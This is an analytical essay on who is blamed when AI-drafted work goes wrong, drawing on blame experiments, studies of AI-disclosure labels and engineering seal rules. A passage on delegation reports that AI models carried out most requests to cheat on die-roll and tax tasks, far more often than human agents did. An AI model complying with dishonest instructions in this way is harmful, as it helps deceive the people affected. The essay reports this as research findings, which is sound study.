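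People in charge of an AI may try to use it as a scapegoat. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Stanford Medical Center gave priority vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms". In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) recounts this episode and tests whether people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind. In one experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read about an unnamed AI, and others read about one named Tony that liked playing the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI and four other parties, including the company.

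Participants assigned 10% of the blame to the AI named Tony and 6% to the unnamed AI. The company's share was 23% with Tony and 29% with the unnamed AI, a difference that barely passed a lenient statistical test. In another of Joo's experiments, participants could blame each party as much as they liked. They again blamed an AI with a personality more, but did not blame the company any less. As with the bank sliders, making participants divide a fixed total can make blame appear to move from one party to another.

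Joo's findings don't necessarily contradict those of Nyilasy and colleagues, who found that the AI's apparent mind did not explain their effect. An AI that can make intentional decisions also seems more autonomous, so the two studies may have partly measured the same thing. They disagree more on how people judge themselves. Joo cites an earlier study in which participants took responsibility for good outcomes and tended to hold the AI responsible for bad ones.

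### Compared with whom?

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's thought experiment into a study with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system that makes its own decisions.

In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. They held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI. The average for general and pilot together was about the same in both versions, so the blame that the AI pilot avoided seems to have shifted to the general. But participants still held him less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb.

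So observers blame a general who sends an AI more than one who sends a human, but less than a person who does the deed himself. If the same pattern held for the valve letter, observers would blame the manager more for a wrong price sent by an AI than for one sent by a trainee, but less than for one she typed herself. Feier and colleagues also found that people who relied on a failing machine fared better than people who failed themselves.

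However, neither experiment involved a person who sees the machine's work before it does harm. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, studied a case more like the manager's. In 2023 they asked 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about Robin, who either writes a blog post by hand using information from the internet or has a language model write it, then quickly skims the post and publishes it. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation.

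Participants gave Robin less credit for the useful post if a standard language model had written it. The drop was 19 points out of 100 in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore. For the harmful post, American and Chinese participants blamed Robin about equally whether or not Robin had used the model, and British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using it. One American explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

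Some participants read that Robin's language model had learned from Robin's own earlier writing. They gave Robin most of the credit back but still didn't reduce the blame.

| Person judged | Compared with | Blame on that person |
|---|---|---|
| Employee paired with an AI (Nyilasy and colleagues) | Employee paired with a colleague | Larger share |
| General who sent an AI pilot (Kneer and Christen) | General who sent a human pilot | More |
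| General who sent an AI pilot (Kneer and Christen) | Human pilot who dropped the bomb | Less |
| Person who relied on a failing algorithm (Feier and colleagues) | Person who failed personally | Less punishment |
| Blogger who published an AI's text (Earp and colleagues) | Blogger who wrote it by hand | Same, or more in Britain |

Robin, the blogger, probably got no relief from blame because Robin could have read the post properly before publishing it. In the other story, the general had no chance to stop the AI pilot once he had sent it. A manager who signs the valve letter is in Robin's position, but she is more like the general if the software sends the letter overnight.

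Blame also depends on how clear the cause is. In the bank stories, nobody knew who had made the mistake, so participants had to judge by who seemed to be in charge. In the war story, the pilot was clearly the cause, and Americans and Germans rated even the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale. An audit that traced the €41 to the AI might therefore lead the manager's colleagues to blame her less, unless it also showed that she had never read the letter.

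### Mock jurors

Experiments with mock jurors also compare a professional who agrees with an AI to one who contradicts it. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues published one about radiologists in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

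The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI had either caught or missed the problem, and some participants also learned about the AI's error rates. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
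| The AI also missed it, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist may have been blamed slightly less when the AI made the same mistake, and was blamed much more when the AI got it right. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic that never fails, so they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That makes sense when the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, but it less obviously explains the fall from 50% to 33%, where both had missed the bleed. If the error rate was low, participants may instead have thought that the AI's all-clear was a good reason to believe the scan was normal.

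Blame also depends on how the radiologist worked. In a follow-up by the same team with nearly 300 mock jurors, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so the jurors seem to have given credit for the extra effort.

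Studies of cancer treatment show a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctor gave either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, and in 2023 and 2024 participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made that decision.

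| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For both doses, participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose. Most of the differences are small, and two of the six could easily be due to chance (the German adults on the unusual dose and the physicians on the standard one). The German physicians gave the AI's support the most weight when the dose was unusual, which matters because a German court would consult such physicians. Since an AI advised the doctor in every version, the experiment can't show whether a doctor who uses AI is better off than one who doesn't.

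In these medical cases the AI gave a second opinion. The AI that drafted the valve letter can't give the manager one, because it made the mistake she was supposed to catch. But suppose the firm used another program to check outgoing orders, and it warned her that €41 was almost three times the price under discussion. If she sent the letter anyway, observers would probably judge her as harshly as they judged the radiologist who missed what the AI had found.

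### The AI or the mark?

None of these experiments compared blame for the same AI-made work with and without an AI-authorship mark. They varied whether an AI was involved, what it did or how the researchers described it. Longin and colleagues came closest by removing the AI label, but their participants then believed the driver had a different kind of device. The valve letter, in contrast, comes from the same AI whether or not the manager discloses it.

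*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that describing an AI as a tool or as an agent affected how human-like it seemed, which in turn affected how people allocated responsibility. People might therefore judge the same letter differently if it were labelled "Drafted with AI assistance" rather than "Drafted by Tony, our AI purchasing agent." Joo's results suggest that people would blame Tony more, but not that they would blame the manager less.

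There is more research on labels in journalism, but it mostly examines whether readers find news credible and trust it, not whom they blame for errors. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026) reviews 47 such studies. Most of the findings on credibility showed no effect or one that depended on circumstances such as the topic. A reader could find a labelled article just as believable as an unlabelled one and still judge its editor differently when it turned out to be wrong.

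A simple comparison of letters with and without the mark could also mislead, because people who see no mark may not know that an AI was involved. To separate the effect of using an AI from the effect of disclosing it, researchers would need a third group that learns about the AI from an investigator after the mistake. For example, the average blame on the manager might be 60 points if observers never hear about the AI, 66 if the investigator reveals it and 58 if the letter disclosed it from the start. Using an AI would then have raised her blame by 6 points, and disclosing it from the start would have lowered it by 8. Researchers who left out the third group would find only the 2-point difference between 60 and 58, and might conclude that the mark hardly matters.

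## Does marking AI use change how the person who used it behaves?

The manager might read the valve draft less carefully if she knows it will go out with "Drafted with AI assistance" at the bottom, because the supplier will have been warned. She might also read it less carefully because an AI wrote it and its drafts are usually fine. Only the first would be an effect of the mark, but most of the research is about effects like the second.

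### What using an AI does

Handing a task to an AI can make people less honest, at least if they can keep their instructions vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 Americans watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

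| How participants reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let participants choose whether to use the machine, and those who did behaved almost identically to participants in the first. The 15% figure is a little harsh, since anyone who set the dial even one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the order of the results makes sense, because telling a machine to report a six whenever you roll a two is plainly lying, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine.

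People often delegate selfish decisions to other people as well, to reduce their own moral responsibility, as Tontrup and Sprigman point out in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. When Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in ordinary language, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat on the die rolls more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about taxes, the difference was small. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85%.

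The agents themselves differed much more. Humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat outright, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%, depending on the task. (The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.)

None of these participants had to mark their use of AI, so they became less honest even without a label to use as an excuse. The manager at the pump firm might never type a false delivery record into a letter herself, but she might tell the AI to "make our record sound good" and sign whatever comes back. If the letter turns out to be false, she can deny fault, and nothing in the prompt will prove otherwise.

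People may also be more willing to let an AI share the blame when judging themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three experiments with 1,259 people in total. In the first two, participants read about an act, imagined that either they or someone else had done it, and then judged it on scales from −50 (very bad, a lot of blame) to 50.

| What happened | Judging themselves | Judging someone else |
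|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car on its "Assertive" setting hit a pedestrian | −32.6 | −36.0 |
| Someone kept $8 of a shared $10 after an AI adviser called that ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Someone kept $8 of a shared $10 after an AI adviser called that unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves less harshly when the AI had approved the selfish choice and more harshly when it had objected. Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI responsible for wrongs they commit themselves but not for wrongs other people commit. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because the car experiment asked how aware the car seemed, for instance how well it could feel what was happening around it, and they treated the answers as a measure of its responsibility. Also, no participant read about a human adviser, so a friend who called the split ethical might have been just as good an excuse.

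In one of the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave themselves less responsibility than others gave an employee, by 8 points when the partner was an AI and by 10 points when the partner was human. So people may simply be lenient towards themselves and use an AI as an excuse when one is available.

People who feel that a text isn't theirs may still put their name to it. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each participant wrote one card alone, edited up to 30 words of an AI's card, picked one of three AI cards, and accepted one AI card unchanged. They then posted the cards on a website, where they could name anyone as the author. Participants tended not to see the AI's text as their own, but they also tended not to name the AI as its author. The more influence they had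 over a card, the more it felt like theirs. In the second experiment, 96 people were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI.

The experiments suggest that the manager could sign the valve letter without feeling that it is hers. But they used postcards, on which little depends, and measured feelings of ownership, not how carefully people checked the text. If feeling ownership makes people careful, having her write the line with the price herself might help more than any mark.

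### What saying so might do

People who mark their AI use may feel that being open about it entitles them to take less care. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people allow themselves something questionable after doing something good.

The classic test of whether disclosure changes behavior involved human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to guess the value of a jar of coins after hearing an adviser's estimate. As *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) recounts, the guessers were paid for accuracy. The advisers knew more about the jar, but some of them earned more if the guess was high. The advisers exaggerated more when the guessers were told about this conflict of interest than when it stayed secret, and the guessers generally did not discount the advice as much as they should have.

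An invented example shows how this can leave the guesser worse off. Suppose the jar holds $15. If the adviser's interest is secret, she says $18 and the guesser believes her. If her interest is disclosed, she says $22. The guesser takes off $2 to be safe and guesses $20, which is $5 too high instead of $3.

The same three researchers later found a similar effect with house prices. They still thought transparency was desirable, as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

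Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate, and they also had a strategic reason to, since a listener who expects bias will discount what they say. The strategic reason doesn't carry over to the valve letter, because the manager gains nothing by adding a wrong price. (She might have a different one. If she expects the supplier to check marked letters closely, she can save time by leaving the checking to him.)

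The licensing explanation could also apply to marking AI use, but probably less strongly. The advisers had disclosed a motive for misleading people, and then acted on it. The manager has disclosed only that she used a tool, and she wants the price to be right at least as much as the supplier does.

Later research found that disclosure can also improve behaviour. *Nothing to Declare*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure led advisers to avoid conflicts of interest, an option the advisers in the coin experiment did not have. Real disclosure laws have had mixed effects. In American states that made drug companies' payments to doctors public, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more, according to research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Perhaps the doctors who had accepted little preferred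 to have nothing to disclose, while the others got used to having their payments made public.

The manager could likewise avoid embarrassment by writing important orders herself, or by checking the AI's draft carefully enough that she doesn't mind the label. She could also leave the label off, whereas the coin advisers had no control over what the guessers learned.

There is some direct evidence on AI labels and effort, but it concerns labels on other people's work. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands rated three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half learned that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and half that a marketing professional had. The researchers then invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The AI label lowered that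 share by 3.4 percentage points. The drop came mainly from the Dutch participants, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Participants who saw the AI label also found the task slightly less meaningful.

In an earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues discuss, people typed about 19% more words in a later task if the story they had started reading carried an AI label. But that task included only people who had agreed to do extra work to read the rest of the story, so the two results are hard to compare. Inventing slogans and copying text also differ from looking for mistakes. At the pump firm, either result would apply, if at all, to a colleague who receives a labelled draft, and it isn't clear whether the label would make that colleague more or less careful.

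### How to test whether a mark makes people careless

Researchers could test whether marking her own letter makes the manager careless by asking people to check AI-drafted order letters against a supplier's quotation, after planting a wrong price in some of the letters. Everyone would know that an AI had written the drafts. Before anyone started reading, the researchers would tell a random half that their letters would go out with "Drafted with AI assistance" at the foot, and the other half that theirs would not. They would then count how many wrong prices each group caught and how often each group opened the quotation.

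Researchers testing whether the mark changes behavior would have to assign it themselves. If participants could choose, careful people might choose the mark more often, and it would look as if the mark had made them careful.

If the marked group caught fewer errors, people might have felt licensed to take less care, or they might have expected the recipient to catch what they missed. To help separate these explanations, the researchers should also tell a random half of each group that nobody will check the letters after them. If the mark still made those people less careful, licensing would be the likelier explanation. The researchers could also have half the participants in every group sign each letter by name, to test whether signing protects against this loss of care.

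The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 60% of people caught a wrong price without the mark and 55% caught it with the mark, researchers who gave each person one letter would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm that sends 400 letters a night could reach about 3,000 letters in about a week, though it would have to make sure the planted errors never reached a supplier.

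### What honesty costs

Marking AI use can make people careless only if they mark it, and they have good reasons not to. Nikolova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schilke and Reimann as evidence that disclosing AI use erodes trust in the source. In Nikolova and colleagues' own study, participants also rated the slogans lower and trusted the supposed author less when the label named an AI.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, measured how disclosing AI help changes the ratings writers receive. They collected short essays and stories from 407 people who had written alone, had ChatGPT polish their text, or had ChatGPT write the first draft. Another 786 people rated the pieces from one to five stars, and about half of these raters learned how the writers had used ChatGPT. Raters gave both essays and stories lower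 ratings when they knew ChatGPT had written the first draft. Those who were confident in their own writing rated such essays about a third of a star lower.

Even a third of a star can matter a lot in a competition. Essays that ChatGPT had drafted made up 63.6% of the top tenth without disclosure and 24.5% with it. The ranking of the stories hardly changed.

Disclosure also seemed to weaken the link between the writers and their work. Li and colleagues asked the raters how far they saw the writers as the articles' creators, gave them credit and held them responsible. Raters who knew that ChatGPT had written the first drafts scored the writers lower than raters who knew nothing about AI use. This comes close to testing whether a mark reduces responsibility, but the two groups weren't judging the same articles, because the raters who knew nothing about AI use had read a mixture of all three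 kinds of writing. The score also combined credit with responsibility, and Earp and colleagues found that using an AI can reduce the credit people get without reducing their blame.

The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. For pieces that ChatGPT had drafted, it came mainly from raters less familiar with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues also suggest that writers who let ChatGPT write the first draft may still get higher ratings after disclosure than people who wrote alone. They can't be sure, because the writers had chosen their own method. If so, a writer who cares only about ratings does best by using ChatGPT and not disclosing it.

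### Who keeps quiet

Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, list things that could affect whether writers disclose AI use, such as whether readers could detect it anyway, the penalty for hiding it, and whether other writers disclose. They also cite research in which people hid their AI use because they expected readers to judge them for it.

Writers may also honestly believe that there is nothing to disclose. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), 727 people each read a short description of AI-assisted writing, such as a cover letter or a tutorial. They imagined being either the writer or a reader and answered whether the writer needed to disclose the AI use. When the writer had given the AI little guidance, the odds of answering yes were about 80% lower for participants in the writer's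 role than for those in the reader's. For example, if 70% of those in the reader's role said yes, about 32% of those in the writer's role would.

That gap almost disappears in the researchers' statistical model if the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it. Readers care most about disclosure when the AI took the lead, but writers seem to care less about it then. These were opinions about imaginary situations, but if people act on them, the letters the manager has thought about least will also be the least likely to carry a mark.

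Money can have the same effect. For example, serious errors might appear in 2% of a careful freelance writer's AI-drafted reports and 10% of a careless one's. Their client pays €20 less for marked reports and checks them, but accepts unmarked reports without checking. If the client finds an error, the writer loses €500.

Marking therefore costs the careful writer an average of €30 a report (€20 plus 2% of €500) and the careless one €70 (€20 plus 10% of €500). If a writer who hides the AI use has a 10% chance of being caught and then loses €400, hiding it costs an average of €40 a report, so only the careful writer will mark her reports. The worst reports then end up unmarked, which is the kind of selective marking that misled the auditor.

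The client could double the penalty for hiding the AI, raising the penalty's average cost to €80, so that both writers would mark their reports. The careless writer could then save €40 a report by checking as well as the careful one does, so the mark might make her more careful. But if the client stopped checking marked reports, marking would cost each writer only the €20, and the careless one would have no financial reason to look for her mistakes.

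## What does an engineer's seal promise about work the engineer did not draw?

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers. Each engineer has a personal seal, a stamp or electronic mark with the engineer's name and licence number, that goes on final plans and reports. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says the signature and seal show that the engineer is taking "personal and professional responsibility" for the contents.

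The pump firm's manager could bind her firm to a letter she had never read. An engineer who seals drawings he has never read is also responsible for them, but he has broken a rule too, even if the design is perfect. His seal vouches for how the drawings were made. A lawyer's signature on a brief is closer to a seal because it certifies a reasonable inquiry, but the lawyer can make that inquiry after someone else has finished writing, while an engineer generally has to be involved much earlier.

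### From conception to completion

A seal requires a level of involvement that engineers call "responsible charge". NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* quotes a position statement that defines it as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or have authority over the people who make them. Reviewing finished documents without having taken part in the design is not enough. A reviewer can check that a beam is the right size for the load written on the drawing, but may not find out that nobody asked how many people would stand on the beam.

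Engineers have disagreed about how much involvement sealing a plan requires. In 1986 NSPE's ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed plans without checking them in detail because he lacked the time and trusted his staff. The board found this unethical, and its reasoning implied that he had to do all the work behind the drawings himself. Many engineers objected that firms didn't work that way.

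In Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, the ethics board softened its position and said engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design software. They could use the software themselves or direct others who did, as long as they checked the plans "in some detail" and carefully directed the work. The board already expected AI to come next, and it warned that software could become a "crutch or substitute for judgement" and that engineers might adopt a solution they didn't fully understand because they trusted the system.

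A court later accepted an engineer's involvement that began after the plans were drawn. An architect had drawn plans for a warehouse and office in Missouri but refused to seal them until the builder paid him another $17,000. The builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the plans were substandard, but the state board suspended Bird for three years because he had not supervised the architect.

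The Supreme Court of Missouri, in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008), overturned the suspension. It ruled that Bird had "prepared" the plans, as the statute required, by reviewing them thoroughly, making the changes and accepting responsibility for everything. He did not have to draft them from scratch. However, the judges said an engineer must directly supervise work by people who have no licence. An AI has no licence either, so this ruling probably wouldn't protect an engineer who first saw an AI's design when it was finished.

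### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways collapsed into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan ran the project under him.

In the original design, steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so each connection between a rod and a walkway carried only that walkway's load. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods, one to hold the upper walkway and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper connections, which now had to carry both walkways. Duncan approved the change without the necessary calculations. The original connections had only 60% of the strength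 the building code required, and the ones Havens built had 31%.

Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design the connections, as fabricators often did. But his drawings looked like finished designs, and Havens treated them that way. When a technician asked about the change to two rods, Duncan said it was basically the same as the original. Each firm relied on the other to design the connections, and neither made sure they were strong enough.

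Gillum argued that he couldn't be responsible for drawings Havens made after Gillum had sealed his own. He had no authority over Havens' employees, and without it, he testified, "I cannot accept the responsibility for anything that they do." The argument is serious because it usually seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control.

The Missouri Court of Appeals rejected it in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Under the state's statute, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had not done so. His duty was "non-delegable", meaning he could hand over the task but not the responsibility, and professional custom could not override the statute. The court also found that Gillum himself had been grossly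 negligent, partly because he had not made sure the designs were sound before sealing them. It upheld the decision to revoke both men's licences.

The two engineers also pointed out that specifying ordinary steel for the rods instead of high-strength steel, one of their mistakes, had not caused the collapse, because the rods held. The court replied that this was a disciplinary case, not a claim for damages, so the board could have disciplined them even if nothing had fallen.

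An engineer who blames an AI has a weaker argument than Gillum did. Havens employed engineers who could design the connections, and Gillum couldn't give them orders. An engineer can instruct an AI tool however he likes and reject what it produces. If he says that every firm trusts the software, he is relying on custom, which did not help Gillum.

Missouri lets engineers limit what a seal covers. According to FindLaw's *Personal seal, how used*, they can attach a signed and sealed statement that specifies which documents, or parts of documents, the seal authenticates and disclaims responsibility for the rest. An engineer who seals a set of plans and only adds the note "Sheets 4 to 9 drafted with AI" is still responsible for those sheets. He may avoid that responsibility by writing "My seal does not cover sheets 4 to 9", but then anyone reading the plans can see that no engineer has vouched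 for those sheets, and officials could refuse a permit until one does.

### Plan stamping

An engineer may seal drawings that somebody else made, but sealing work without having been in charge of it is called plan stamping. This can happen even when the engineer's own firm made the drawings. In NSPE's Case 20-2, a public agency decided how to repair each section of its underground utility lines, hired a firm to draw up the plans, and then wanted the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified and had reviewed the drawings, but the agency had made all the engineering decisions and had not handed over the data on the condition of the lines. NSPE's ethics board concluded that sealing the drawings would be unethical and that the agency's own engineers should seal them instead.

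Penalties can be severe. At the time of the Hyatt collapse, engineers in Missouri committed a misdemeanour if they sealed plans they had neither prepared nor personally supervised. Boards can also suspend or revoke a licence. North Carolina's licensing board can restrict the kind of work an engineer does, order further education or require another exam, according to *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation by a board official (Evans, 2026).

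North Carolina also makes engineers prove that they were in responsible charge. In a dispute over the valve letter, the supplier would have to prove that the letter was the pump firm's, but an engineer under investigation has to produce the calculations, drawings and other records that show how he directed the work. An auditor can learn far more from those records than from a note saying that an AI drafted the plans.

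But somebody has to ask for the records. Only 12% of the North Carolina board's cases in the 2025 fiscal year came from the board itself, while 40% came from the public. Evans does not say how many of the 164 cases involved plan stamping. An engineer who stamps plans that happen to be sound may never attract a complaint.

Some seals are forged. Evans describes a nationwide rise in fraud on freelance websites, where people sell engineering work under false credentials, often using a real engineer's licence number. An engineer whose number was stolen can truthfully say the work isn't theirs. Evans adds that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents, and asks whether engineers will eventually have to use only authenticated electronic seals. Such seals would make it easier to prove who sealed a plan, but they couldn't show whether that person had directed the work.

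### An AI-drafted report and an AI-drafted design

NSPE's ethics board applied these rules to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was strong technically but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. So Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and the design, although the design tool was new to the market and Engineer A had not used it before.

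Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. Engineer A gave the design only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to fit the site. Neither document mentioned the AI.

The client thought the report read as if two authors had written it, but was otherwise satisfied. The design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

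The ethics board reached three conclusions:

1. *The report was partly ethical.* Engineer A was competent and had checked the text properly. But Engineer A had entered the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission, and had left out necessary technical citations.
2. *Using AI to draft the design was not unethical in itself.* Sealing the result without having been in responsible charge was.
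3. *Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI*, unless the contract required it. Engineers should nevertheless "consider disclosing" AI use when it plays a significant role.

The first conclusion is surprisingly lenient if reviewing a finished document is never enough. The ethics board compared Engineer A's review to checking an intern's draft, and found that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control. One possible reason to treat the report differently from the design is that an engineer who knows the subject can check a description of a contaminant against published sources. A design involves decisions, such as which safety features to include, and a reviewer can easily fail to notice that one was never made.

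The opinion doesn't settle whether a thorough review would have been enough for the design. It mostly criticises Engineer A for checking too little. But it also says engineers should set guidelines and constraints for an AI, as they would for an intern, and challenge its recommendations, so a careful check at the end would probably not have been enough on its own.

### Telling the client

The discussion and the conclusion differ on disclosure. According to the discussion, AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the rule that engineers must give credit to those who deserve it. That rule is part of NSPE's code of ethics, so disclosure sounds like a duty. But the conclusion treats AI like any other design software, which engineers don't have to disclose.

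The two passages seem to rest on different views of AI, though one could reconcile them by reading the discussion as advice, since it also says that best practices "suggest" telling clients when AI contributes substantially. AI may deserve credit if it is a contributor, like a colleague, but not if it is a tool, like drafting software. The tool view is more convincing here, because the credit rule mainly protects people whose work others might pass off as their own, and leaving a program uncredited does not harm it.

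The client has better reasons to want disclosure. A client who knew about the AI might have checked the design more closely, and a less observant one might not have noticed that safety features were missing. Engineer A also needed permission to put the client's information into the AI tool, and could hardly have asked without mentioning the tool. So in this case confidentiality would in practice have required some disclosure, even though the ethics board found no general duty to disclose.

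Nothing in the opinion suggests that disclosure would have excused the design. If Engineer A had written "drafted with AI" on every sheet, the second conclusion would have been the same.

### A design produced in minutes

Suppose the pump firm needs a steel platform with 40 connections, and an AI produces the drawings in three minutes. No engineer can supervise each step in that time, so if responsible charge meant watching the work as it happened, nobody could be in responsible charge of these drawings.

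But responsible charge is mainly about decisions. Before the AI starts, the engineer can decide what loads the platform must carry, which code applies and what should happen if one connection fails. He can then question the first set of drawings, change the constraints and run the software again. An engineer who receives the finished drawings from the pump firm and is asked only for a seal has made none of these decisions. He is in much the same position as the engineer in the utility case.

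Licensing boards have begun to issue guidance along these lines. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires engineers to oversee all the data that goes into the AI, take part while the work is in progress and be able to reproduce the output without AI. They must also keep records of the inputs, the outputs and how they validated them. Keeping those records could be difficult in some firms. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Program*, from the structural engineers' association NCSEA, warns that employees often use personal chatbot accounts where firms have no clear AI policy.

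The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings together the state boards, adopted a more general statement in 2025. Under it, engineers should check AI results independently, document methods, data and assumptions, and not use AI for work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to the state's engineers in January 2026 in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. The board noted that the statement was not Idaho law and that AI-generated plans were becoming noticeably more common nationwide.

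The North Carolina guidelines and the NCEES statement both rely on a responsible engineer and good records, with no instruction to put an AI mark on plans. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, makes a similar argument in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), speaking for herself and not for the council. She thinks investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility, instead of asking "Did the licensee use AI?" An AI mark would show only whether the engineer used AI.

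These rules limit how much time AI can save. Suppose an engineer needs half an hour to check each of the platform's 40 connections independently, or 20 hours in all. If he used to spend another 40 hours on the drawings, AI can save him most of those 40 hours but not the 20 hours of checking. A competitor who reviews the whole platform in one hour spends 90 seconds on each connection and can charge far less. Their seals look the same, so the client can't tell which engineer checked the connections independently without seeing the records.

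An engineer's independent check can be worth having even if AI soon makes fewer mistakes than he does, but he has to do his own calculations. Suppose the AI gets one connection in 1,000 wrong. If the engineer recalculates every connection and catches 49 of every 50 errors, only one connection in 50,000 will still be wrong. If he only glances at the drawings and catches one error in ten, about one in 1,100 will still be wrong.

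North Carolina's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce the output is harder to defend if it means more than redoing the calculations that show a design is safe. An AI might compare 10,000 layouts and find a lighter platform that no engineer would have thought of. The engineer might be able to prove that it was safe but not to come up with it himself. He could seal it if he only had to redo the calculations, but not if he had to be able to arrive at the same design without AI, although the public would be just as safe.

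A 2003 Missouri rule, which the Supreme Court of Missouri mentions in a footnote, is a possible model. It lets an engineer take over a design if, for example, the original engineer is no longer available. The new engineer must compile a complete design file, including calculations and building code research, and make any necessary changes, but need not redo the drafting. The rule was not written for AI, but if it were applied to the platform, the engineer could keep the three-minute drawings as long as he did the 20 hours of engineering himself.

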